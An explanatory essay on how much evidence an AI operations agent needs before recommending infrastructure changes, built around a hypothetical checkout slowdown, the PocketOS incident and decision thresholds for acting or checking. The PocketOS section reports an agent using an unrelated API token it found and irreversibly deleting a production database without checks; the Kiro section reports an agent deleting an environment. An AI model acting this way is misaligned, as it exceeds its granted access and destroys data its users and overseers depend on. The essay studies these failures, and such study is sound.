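# The evidence an AI agent should have before recommending an infrastructure change

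## What an agent's recommendation claims and what can support it

An infrastructure change is any alteration to running computer systems or their configuration, such as a restart, a permissions edit, a deletion or the addition of servers. Engineers have long used monitoring data to decide on these changes, and AI agents now do part of that work. An agent here is a program in which a language model calls tools, reads the results and picks its next step. With access to a company's monitoring data, it can investigate a fault and recommend a specific change, which a person or another program may then carry out. There is no agreed standard for how much evidence such a recommendation needs.

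### A slow checkout

An online shop runs its checkout on 60 servers, which share one database with the shop's other services. At 14:00 an engineer pushes a new configuration file that lowers each checkout server's limit on open database connections from 40 to 10. By 14:10 the slowest one per cent of checkout requests take more than three seconds, up from the usual half a second, and the monitoring system raises an alert.

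The agent picks up the alert and starts with the telemetry, the data that a system emits about its behaviour. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such data, divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate. Logs are timestamped messages from individual components. A trace follows a single request through the services that handle it. The checkout's metrics show that the slowdown began at 14:08. Its logs contain hundreds of messages about requests that timed out waiting for a database connection, and a trace of one slow request shows that it spent 2.6 of its 3.1 seconds waiting for one.

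The agent then finds the 14:00 push in the record of recent changes. It also finds a runbook, a written procedure for a known kind of problem, with advice to restore the previous configuration if checkout slows down after a push. The agent's root cause analysis (RCA), the work of tracing a failure from its symptom to the fault behind it, ends with the new connection limit. The agent recommends a rollback, a return to the earlier version of the file, and says it is 90% confident.

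### Four claims in one recommendation

The on-call engineer sees one proposal, but it contains four claims:

1. Something is wrong with the checkout.
2. The 14:00 configuration change is the cause.
3. Rolling the change back will fix it.
4. Rolling it back will do no greater harm than the slowdown does.

Any of these can be false while the other three are true. Suppose the new file also added bulk orders from business customers, which always take longer, to the response times that the shop measures. The change would then have raised the figure, and a rollback would harmlessly lower it, but no customer would have waited longer than before. Or suppose the slowdown is real, but a stuck background job is causing it. The rollback restarts the servers, which kills the job, and checkout recovers, so the configuration file wrongly appears to have caused the slowdown.

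The fix can fail even if the diagnosis is right. Ten minutes of failed payments may have left a queue of retries long enough to keep the database busy by itself, and undoing the change does not empty the queue. The rollback could also do harm. The engineer may have cut the limit because the shop had moved its database that morning to a smaller machine, which accepts 2,000 connections in all. After a rollback, sixty servers with 40 connections each could try to open 2,400. Checkout would speed up, but customers would be unable to log in because the login service could no longer reach the database.

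Operations manuals already make some of these distinctions. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), separates "what's broken" from "why". Under *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, engineers follow a playbook to identify the root cause of an issue and a runbook to mitigate it.

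### Evidence of a fault and of its cause

Metrics are the main evidence that something is wrong, provided somebody has checked what they count. Google warns that failed requests often return very quickly, so a latency figure that includes them can mislead. Average latency can therefore rise because a service has stopped failing. An average can also hide slow requests, since a service that averages 100 milliseconds may still keep one request in a hundred waiting for five seconds. An alert alone doesn't prove much either. The team behind Bigtable, a Google storage service, once received so many alerts that it often missed the few problems that affected users. In the checkout case, the agent could time a test purchase from outside to find out whether customers are really waiting.

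The cause is harder to establish from logs because log messages usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. This is one reason to read them alongside traces. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models and log analysis, notes that engineers rarely rely on logs alone, instead combining them with metrics, traces, past incidents, runbooks and configuration data.

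The checkout's logs, metrics and traces show that requests wait for a connection, but not why. The connection limit may be too low, or the database may be slow, so that each query holds its connection for longer. Google recommends measuring a database's speed both from the web server and from the database itself. If the database's own measurements show its usual query times, a slow database is ruled out, leaving the connection limit and the network between the web server and the database as possible causes.

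A push shortly before a slowdown is suspicious, and Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another chapter of the handbook, calls recent changes a productive place to start. The chapter treats diagnosis as testing a series of hypotheses, ideally with tests that rule one group of explanations in and another out. If the new file reached the checkout servers in batches, the rollout provides something close to such a test. A general database problem would be a poor explanation if the servers slowed down in the order they received the file while those still on the old one stayed fast.

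A case from the same chapter shows how a plausible correlation can fail such a test. An application on Google's App Engine platform had become nearly ten times slower. A developer noticed that one type of database call had increased along with the delay, which pointed to a missing index. But the engineers then saw that images, which never came from that database, had also slowed down, and this ruled out the missing index. The cause was an old bug in the application's access control. An automated security scan had triggered it, creating thousands of needless access-list entries that the application checked on every request.

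Real evidence can also point to the wrong cause during an outage. When much of its network failed, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for other firms' websites, at first suspected a very large attack. In fact, a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that its traffic-routing software loaded, and the software failed because the file exceeded a built-in limit. Computer Weekly reported that two observations had misled the engineers. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. The network also kept recovering briefly, because a database cluster rebuilt the file every five minutes and only the updated part of the cluster produced the bad version.

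Language models make a related mistake. In one incident from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing cloud failures from incident reports, a model correctly named file upload as the affected function but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. The true cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. *CloudIR-Bench* also reports that many root causes have the form "A due to B", where A is already in the incident summary, so a model that repeats A and gets B wrong can still score well on measures of word overlap. A fluent paragraph about slow checkouts is therefore very weak evidence that an agent has found the cause.

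### Evidence that the change will work

The checkout runbook records that a rollback was once the right response to a problem of this kind. How strongly that supports a rollback now depends on whether the problem is the same and whether the system has changed since. AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* recommends that a second team member validate each new procedure by running it, and lists runbooks that no longer match the systems among the common failings. The shop's runbook could have been correct until the morning of the incident, when the database moved to a smaller machine.

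If three earlier slowdowns ended after a rollback, an agent has good reason to expect that a rollback will end a fourth. But if each rollback also restarted the servers, those incidents are poor evidence that the configuration was at fault, because the restarts may have ended the slowdowns.

In a major outage, Google advises engineers to first get the service working as well as they can, for example by diverting traffic, and to preserve the logs so they can look for the cause later. The engineers in the App Engine case did roughly this. With a public launch a week away and the cause still unknown, they recommended moving the application to the most powerful type of machine on offer, and the delay fell to an acceptable level. A rule requiring a proven cause before any change would have blocked this sensible decision. Knowing the trigger would not have been enough either, because the needless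 entries stayed in the database after the scan had finished. The application returned to normal once its developers had fixed the bug and removed those entries.

A change can itself be a test. Google describes two ways to test a hypothesis. One is to compare it with existing telemetry, and the other is "treating" the system, which means changing it in a controlled way and observing the result. Treatment can have side effects that distort later tests, and it exposes customers to the change before anyone knows whether it works.

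### Evidence about harm

Averdunk's *30 sec sre blast radius*, an engineer's note from IBM, defines blast radius as the extent of the impact that a bad configuration change or system failure can have. Rolling back the checkout file changes 60 servers, but its blast radius includes every service that uses the shared database.

A dry run reports what a change would do without making it. *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes the dry run in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The server handles the request like any other, except that it does not save the result. It fills in default values, validates the object, runs the usual checks and returns the final object. If one of those checks is an add-on whose configuration does not declare it free of side effects in a dry run, the server rejects the request.

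For the checkout, a dry run would catch an invalid file. Comparing its result with the current configuration would also show everything else the old version lacks, which matters more when a company changes its systems quickly. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of Google's work on operations agents, points out that when dozens of changes are made in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove later bug fixes and security patches. AWS notes that a team can avoid a rollback by using a feature flag, a setting that turns a single feature on or off, to disable the faulty feature.

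A dry run processes no purchases, however, so it can't show how the change affects speed or load. Only a capacity check, which compares what the change will demand with what the system can supply, would reveal that the change requests 2,400 connections when 2,000 are available. The check might well alter the recommendation, because a limit of 25 connections per server would need at most 1,500 and leave 500 for the other services.

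Such checks also go out of date. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note, for example, that diverting traffic from a group of servers may be safe on an ordinary afternoon but dangerous at a regional peak. Teams can do some of the work long before an incident. In *REL08-BP01 Use runbooks for standard activities such as deployment*, AWS asks them to make sure, as part of deployment, that they can roll back without disrupting customers.

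### Recommending and acting

The usual reason for holding an agent's recommendation to a lower standard than an action is that a person will look at it first. The checkout's configuration, for example, stays as it was until someone accepts the agent's proposal.

How much comfort that offers depends on who approves the change and who makes it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out five levels of autonomy, from fully manual work to an agent that manages an entire incident. At the assisted level, the agent investigates and suggests a change, and a person approves it and makes it. Under partial autonomy, a person approves the change and software makes it. Under high autonomy, software also approves the change, but only in specific, well-defined situations. A recommendation that a person would review at one company could therefore start a rollback automatically at another.

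A person's approval may add little if it is given out of habit. The best figures on this come from coding rather than operations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

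Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers' own systems were not at risk. An engineer responsible for a shop's revenue may read more carefully. The decline with repetition is easier to believe because it matches older experience. Google observes that engineers who receive too many alerts begin to skim or ignore them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the same, which they call "rubber-stamping", of people who have to review several times as much machine-written code.

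How an agent presents a request also seems to matter. When the coding agent put forward a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time, although some of those rejections may reflect taste more than caution. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### The open question

The first question is what evidence an agent must have, and for which of the four claims, before anyone acts on its recommendation. The second is how much weight to give its stated confidence, which is 90% in the checkout case. The agent doesn't indicate which claim the 90% covers. If it were right 90% of the time on each claim, and its errors were independent, all four claims would be right together only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). The agent's confidence also needs to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% are right.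 The confidence required before acting depends on how much harm a wrong rollback would do compared with a wrong delay.

Researchers, regulators and cloud companies have arrived at four kinds of answer, which can be combined:

- Fixed evidence requirements name in advance the observations that an agent must collect for a given type of problem, whatever its confidence.
- Measured confidence lets the model's own certainty count, once someone has compared it with the model's record of right and wrong answers.
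- Changes that can be undone allow an agent to try a fix on incomplete evidence, on condition that the system can return to its earlier state if the fix fails.
- Limits on permissions restrict what an agent is able to change at all, so that a recommendation with all four claims wrong can still do only so much damage.

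## The PocketOS deletion: a change made on an unchecked assumption

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, which held customers' data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it didn't recommend the deletion to anyone first.

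There are two first-hand accounts of the deletion. Jer Crane, the company's founder, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the recovery. Both had a stake in the story, since Crane was blaming two suppliers and had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab was defending one of those suppliers. The accounts give the same order of events and differ mainly on access tokens and backups.

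### From a staging task to an empty database

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, where a password or key held by one part of a system was not the one another part expected. Neither account identifies the credential. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the disk storage attached to a service.

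The agent needed an API token to do that, which is a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete storage.

The agent sent one "volumeDelete" request with the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, and PocketOS also lost access to the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's account, and the most recent backup he could restore was three months old.

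Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive on X. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also writes that PocketOS has all its data back.

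He explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used. His account seems to conflict with what Railway had told another customer. On 14 April a customer asked for help in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, and Railway's support bot replied that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups that customers set up themselves. The bot may have been wrong, but nobody about to delete a volume that month had good reason to count on Railway having another copy.

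### Where the press accounts differ

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes a different task, "infrastructure optimisation", and reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources" and bypassed a soft delete (a deletion that can be undone for a set time). Crane's post contains none of this. The soft-delete claim also conflicts with Abdelwahab's account, since at the time Railway offered soft deletes only through its dashboard (the web page where customers manage their services) and not through its API.

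According to LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026), staging and production shared the deleted volume. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms this, but it is possible because Railway calls a volume in one particular environment a "volume instance", and the call that Crane reproduced specifies a volume but no environment. The agent may therefore have meant to delete only staging's storage and deleted production's too, or it may have picked the wrong volume.

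Reports have also overstated the length of the outage and the size of the loss. Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. In Crane's post, he had waited 30 hours for an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* still described significant data gaps on 28 April, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months. Both descriptions fit the situation over the weekend, before Railway had restored the database.

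### What the agent would have had to check

For the deletion to be harmless, the volume had to contain only staging data, the call had to affect only staging, and the token had to be limited to the task or at least unable to reach production. If those conditions failed, PocketOS needed a recent backup that it could restore itself. None of these conditions held. A copy of the data survived, but only Railway could recover it, which took about three days.

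Railway had published most of the information needed to find this out. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, as it stood ten days before the incident, includes read-only queries that list a project's volumes and return the details of a volume in a specific environment. The same page warns that the delete call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

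| What had to be true | What would have settled it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The volume held only staging data | A query listing the project's volumes and their environments | Seconds |
| The call would act on staging alone | The same query, plus the documentation of the delete call | Under a minute |
| The token could not reach production | A read-only query made with the token, or a question to Crane | Seconds for the query, minutes for an answer |
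| PocketOS could still restore a recent backup by itself | The list of caveats on the backup page | Under a minute |

Nobody has measured these times, so they are estimates for an agent with working access. Even if they are several times too low, the reading would have taken a few minutes, a short delay before a change that the documentation calls permanent.

The token is the hardest of the four to check. A read-only query could have shown that it reached production, but not that it could delete things there, which Crane didn't know either. It mattered more whether the agent should have been using the token at all, and only a person could answer that. Someone was probably available to ask, given how quickly Crane contacted Railway. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, writes that he was monitoring the agent at the time, though his own post doesn't mention this.

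Neither account explains why deleting the volume would have fixed anything. One possible reason is that some databases store their passwords on the same volume as their data, so developers sometimes wipe a test database to reset its password. If the stored password was the problem here, changing it would have solved the problem without touching the data. In terms of the four claims in a recommendation, the agent had good evidence that something was wrong in staging, but no known evidence that its change would work or that it would do no greater harm.

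### The "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume's ID, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as "the agent on the record".

The agent's admission is weak evidence of what happened. A language model writes such a reply afterwards, from the conversation so far and the question it has just received, with no log of its reasons to consult. Almost anyone would expect an admission of carelessness after a disaster, and an agent that had looked up the volume and misread the result could have written the same paragraph. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends taking it with "a grain of salt"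 for this reason.

Other sources confirm some of the agent's account. Crane and Abdelwahab both write that nobody had asked for a deletion, and Abdelwahab confirms that the volume belonged to production. The claim about broken rules has weaker support. The one system rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to a hosting company's API is not a git command. The agent arguably broke the spirit of that rule, but Crane goes too far when he writes that it admitted to violating every safety rule it had. Business Today goes further, reporting that the agent admitted to ignoring a prompt warning about "destructive actions", which appears nowhere in the reply that the outlet reprinted.

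Crane's post quotes only the delete call. A full session log would show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened the documentation. We can reasonably infer that it never checked, since the checks would have given the right answer, but we can't confirm this from the post.

### Did the agent lack evidence or have too much access?

On one reading of the incident, the agent acted without evidence it could easily have collected. Abdelwahab partly favors this reading, writing that an agent's working interpretation of its task can drift and that it often gets the difference between production and staging wrong.

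Crane puts most of the blame on the access the agent had. He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He also wants customers to be able to restrict tokens by operation, environment and resource, and backups to be kept away from the data they protect. An article on Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, makes this argument most fully, comparing the agent to a contractor with far too much access. On this view, what the agent knew hardly matters, because PocketOS's written instructions had already failed and another instruction to check the volume first would have worked no better. Techzine draws the same conclusion about rules in prompts.

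Mondaq's article wrongly calls the request "unauthenticated", although it carried a valid token. It also repeats Crane's claim that every Railway token had full rights. Abdelwahab contradicts this, saying customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

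A narrower token might not have saved the database, however. Abdelwahab lists limits on where ordinary tokens work, not on which operations they can perform. Crane needed a token to manage web addresses, presumably those of production services, and a token limited to production could still have reached the production volume. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Crane described Railway's tokens inaccurately, but he was right to demand limits by operation.

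Confirmation prompts are less reliable than they sound. At least in a version from June 2026, Railway's command-line program has confirmation and two-factor prompts. But its built-in examples include a delete command with a "--yes" flag, which presumably answers the confirmation prompt in advance, and an agent can add that flag itself. A person would be a better check, although most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. A prompt that read "this volume contains production data" might work better than a bare request for approval, because the person deciding would see the missing fact.

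The case for an undo period is much stronger. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, and Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes. If the API had worked the same way, he could have restored the database that afternoon, regardless of what the agent had checked. Railway has since made that change, announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), and now also delays deleting backups. But an undo period doesn't help a customer who overwrites a volume instead of deleting it, and the service stays down until somebody notices. Railway still warns that volume backups don't protect against deletion of the volume itself, and recommends separate database dumps for that.

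In this incident, access and missing safeguards better explain why a mistake became a disaster. But those who blame them also claim that better evidence would have made no difference, which is harder to defend.

Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a production database through the same call. antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. Deleting one was a sensible fix, but the customer deleted the wrong one, and a Railway employee replied that the loss was immediate and permanent. The post mentions no AI agent. The customer did not have too much access either, since people must be able to delete their own storage. An undo period would have helped here too, but so would checking which volume held the data.

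An operations agent with permission to delete volumes is in the same position as this customer. Its permissions determine which volumes it can delete, but it still needs evidence to choose the right one.

Software can enforce an evidence rule, so the objection that nobody could have enforced one holds only for rules written into a prompt. Railway's API could, for example, require a deletion request to name the volume's environment and a recent backup stored elsewhere, and verify both before deleting anything. Crane suggested a smaller check of this kind, which would require the caller to type the volume's name. The large cloud companies now build stricter checks into their own operations agents.

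### Amazon's Kiro outage

A similar argument had followed an outage at Amazon's AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers use. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving another Amazon tool.

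In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and called the claim of a second event entirely false. It said the interruption affected only one service, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also told PC Gamer that Kiro requests authorisation before acting and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

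These accounts are compatible. Excessive permissions explain how someone could delete the environment, but not why deleting it seemed like a good idea. Amazon didn't say in its rebuttal what Kiro did or what it had checked first, so it's unclear whether more evidence would have prevented the outage. Amazon blamed permissions and introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, which lets a second person ask what the change is for.

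In March 2026 Amazon faced questions about failures on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody later removed the reference. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company said an engineering team had made an error and Amazon's systems had let it spread too far.

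*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes one failure to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. If that is right, the agent consulted a source, but the source was out of date. A rule that required only a documented basis for each recommendation would have allowed this advice. To catch it, the rule would also have to require that somebody had recently checked the page against the running system.

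## How much certainty a change needs: a calculation from costs

An agent that is 90% sure of its diagnosis may be sure enough to roll back a configuration file but not nearly sure enough to delete a database. The certainty it needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with how much good a correct change would do. Doctors have the same problem when they must decide on a treatment before the diagnosis is certain, and they have had a formula for it since the 1970s.

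### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that an agent's proposal is right, B the benefit of the change if it is right, and H the harm if it is wrong. Over many such proposals, acting gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H. It pays when

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H).

The fraction H / (B + H) is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if the harm is nine times the benefit, it is 90%. The agent in the checkout example is 90% confident, so it could justify any change whose harm is less than nine times its benefit, provided that confidence is accurate. A model's stated confidence is not guaranteed to be accurate.

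Pauker and Kassirer introduced this threshold in 1975. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes it as the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as the difference that treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and H as the difference it makes to one who doesn't. Both compare acting with not acting, so if a slowdown would end by itself in ten minutes, a rollback can save at most ten minutes.

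The original threshold covers only the risk of a wrong diagnosis. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) adds the risk that the treatment fails. An operations agent also needs to account for both risks. If it is right about the cause 70% of the time, and a rollback fixes the problem in 80% of those cases, then p is only 56%.

Two invented changes show how widely thresholds can differ, with gains and losses measured in minutes of lost service. In the first, rolling back the checkout's configuration saves 30 minutes if the diagnosis is right and wastes three if it is wrong. The threshold is therefore a 3/33, or 9%, chance that the diagnosis is right. An agent that was wrong about ten rollbacks in eleven would save as many minutes as it wasted.

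In the second case, a service has run out of disk space. Deleting an old storage volume would restore the service five minutes sooner than adding space would. If the volume holds live data, the shop loses 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours. The threshold is 1,800/1,805, or 99.7%, so at most one deletion in 361 can be wrong.

Now suppose that p is 70% for both. The rollback gains about 20 minutes on average, and the deletion loses more than 500.

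### When another check is worth its time

So far the agent has had only two options, to act or to leave things alone, but it can also look for more evidence. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) included this third option by deriving two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test only between the two.

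Assume that each check takes two minutes, catches 90% of wrong proposals and never rejects a right one. Assume also that the checks are independent, so each catches 90% of the wrong proposals that the others missed. Out of 1,000 proposals, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. One check leaves 30 wrong ones, a second leaves three, and a third leaves 0.3 on average. A proposal that passes one check therefore has a 95.9% chance of being right (700/730). The chance rises to 99.6% after two checks and 99.96% after three.

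For the rollback, even the first check takes more time than it saves. It prevents 270 wrong rollbacks in every 1,000 proposals, and each one prevented saves three minutes, for an average of 0.81 minutes per proposal. But the check takes two minutes per proposal, while customers are still waiting. The agent should skip it and roll back. With these figures, a single check is worth running only if p is between about 8% and 26%.

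The deletion meets its certainty threshold only after all three checks pass. Out of 1,000 proposals, the 700 right deletions save 3,500 minutes and the 0.3 wrong ones lose 540, so the expected gain is about three minutes per proposal. But the agent has to run the first check 1,000 times, the second 730 times and the third 703 times, which takes about 4.9 minutes per proposal, more than the expected gain. The agent should therefore add disk space instead, unless it already has all three results, in which case it would be right to delete the volume.

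Suppose instead that the shop can restore a deleted volume, and a wrong deletion loses ten minutes. The threshold falls to 67%, so the proposal passes at 70% without any checks. One check is still worthwhile, because it takes two minutes and saves 2.7. The table gives the average result for each change in minutes, after subtracting the time spent on checks. Not acting counts as zero.

| Change (starting at p = 70%) | Threshold | No checks | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
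|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback (B = 30, H = 3) | 9% | +20.1 | +18.9 | +17.5 | +16.1 |
| Permanent deletion (B = 5, H = 1,800) | 99.7% | −536.5 | −52.5 | −5.4 | −1.9 |
| Recoverable deletion (B = 5, H = 10) | 67% | +0.5 | +1.2 | 0.0 | −1.4 |

The result for the permanent deletion depends on how long the checks take. If each took less than about 73 seconds, running three checks and then deleting would be the better choice. It would also be better if the agent ran all three at once, because the delay would then be only two minutes. In the PocketOS case, looking up the volume would probably have taken seconds.

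In these calculations, a check has value only if its result can change what the agent does next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to agents that rely on stored information in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* For example, suppose an agent has a delivery address saved 60 days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can send printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The paper also proves that as the harm from an error grows, the best decision can move from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check. Declining without a check can be best because an imperfect check leaves some doubt even when the proposal passes, and if the harm is large enough, that doubt rules out acting.

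In a simulated environment for tool-using agents, Wang and colleagues compared this way of choosing checks with a fixed policy that had the same information. This method spent 33.9% less on checks and let 44% of actions go ahead, compared with 39% under the fixed policy, with no increase in harmful actions at the point of decision.

An agent that declines to recommend a change also needs to pass the incident to someone. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes a diagnosis system for data-centre networks that blocks automated repairs when the evidence is weak and sends engineers a structured summary. According to internal reviews, this cut wrongly triggered repairs by more than 80%. That figure doesn't include the time lost when a correct repair had to wait for a person, so it doesn't show whether abstaining did more good than harm overall.

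*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) measures how often a check is the best first step, using a simulated chemical plant where a group of sensor readings has frozen. Either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a hardware module has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. A two-minute trace would show which, but the plant drifts towards a shutdown in the meantime. Gathering evidence first was best in 15.5% of these ambiguous decisions. In a set of cases weighted towards high stakes, it was best in 33.1% when the plant had no backup channel to switch to.

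The study also shows why people may undervalue checks in hindsight. When the simulation scored every option with the true cause already known, gathering evidence was the best option in only 1.1–1.3% of all decisions. An engineer reviewing an incident also knows the cause, so the two minutes spent tracing the failed link look wasted.

The example simplifies checks to pass or fail, which makes checking look less useful than it is. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a graded test result as a yes or no leads doctors to test too little. Similarly, a query about a storage volume might return the time of its last write, and "three minutes ago" is much stronger evidence of live data than "last month".

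### Checks that fail together

The 99.96% figure assumes that the three checks are independent. Suppose all three read the same inventory, which wrongly lists a live volume as unused. Any wrong proposal that passes the first check will also pass the other two, so three passes provide no more evidence than one. The agent believes it is 99.96% certain and expects to gain about four minutes by deleting the volume, but its actual chance of being right is 95.9%, and it should expect to lose about 69 minutes.

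If even 1% of wrong proposals rest on an error that all three checks share, passing all three brings the agent to only 99.5% certainty, which is below the threshold for the permanent deletion.

Asking a second model to review the proposal may add less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. Their votes together were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

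Newer and better models still tend to make the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. None of these experiments involved infrastructure, where a reviewing model could run its own queries. But if the reviewer only reads the first model's summary, it has the same gaps in its evidence as well as a tendency to make similar errors.

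A model checking its own work is an even weaker check. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six fairly small models verified answers to questions about medical images. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers, and each model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated its error in 79% of cases. If a check on the deletion were this weak, three independent passes would raise p from 70% to only about 87%, even if they never rejected a correct proposal.

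Jin and colleagues got better results when the model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one, and then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. For the storage volume, the equivalent is to check the storage system for the time of the last write to the volume. Asking the model "Is this deletion safe?" can lead it to repeat its earlier reasoning.

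### Harm that is unknown or rare

The agent also needs a figure for H, which people tend to underestimate because they count only a change's first effect. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the cost of an irreversible action includes everything that follows from it, such as later steps that build on the mistake. For the checkout rollback, an H of three minutes would be far too low if the change also locked customers out.

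At 70% certainty, rolling back is still worthwhile on average until H, the harm from a wrong rollback, reaches 70 minutes, so even a large error in estimating H may not change that decision. A much smaller error could change the decision to skip the check, because a two-minute check becomes worthwhile once H exceeds about seven and a half minutes. An agent that is unsure of H therefore has good reason to run a quick capacity check, even if it will probably roll back anyway.

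Rare disasters are a problem for the formula even if the estimates are right. Take a change that saves 30 minutes but has one chance in 10,000 of destroying data worth 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks. Under the formula, the agent should recommend the change, since it gains about 20 minutes on average. But a company that makes such a change 1,000 times a year has nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster. If the disaster would close the company, savings from later changes can't make up for it.

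For this reason, Wang and colleagues require a good average and also limit the probability that the loss exceeds a certain size. An action that breaks this limit can't go ahead. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when a person should confirm an agent's steps, and the only loss it counts is time. It suggests that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system is thought to be.

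Such limits also make sense because a very high p is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one deletion in 361 wrong, a team would need to see about 1,080 deletions in a row without a mistake.

### Setting the numbers before an outage

One objection is that nobody knows B, H or p during an outage. An engineer answering an alert at three in the morning won't estimate to the nearest minute how much time a wrong restart would lose. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on agents that act on speech, concedes that people can usually describe such harm only in words such as "hard to undo".

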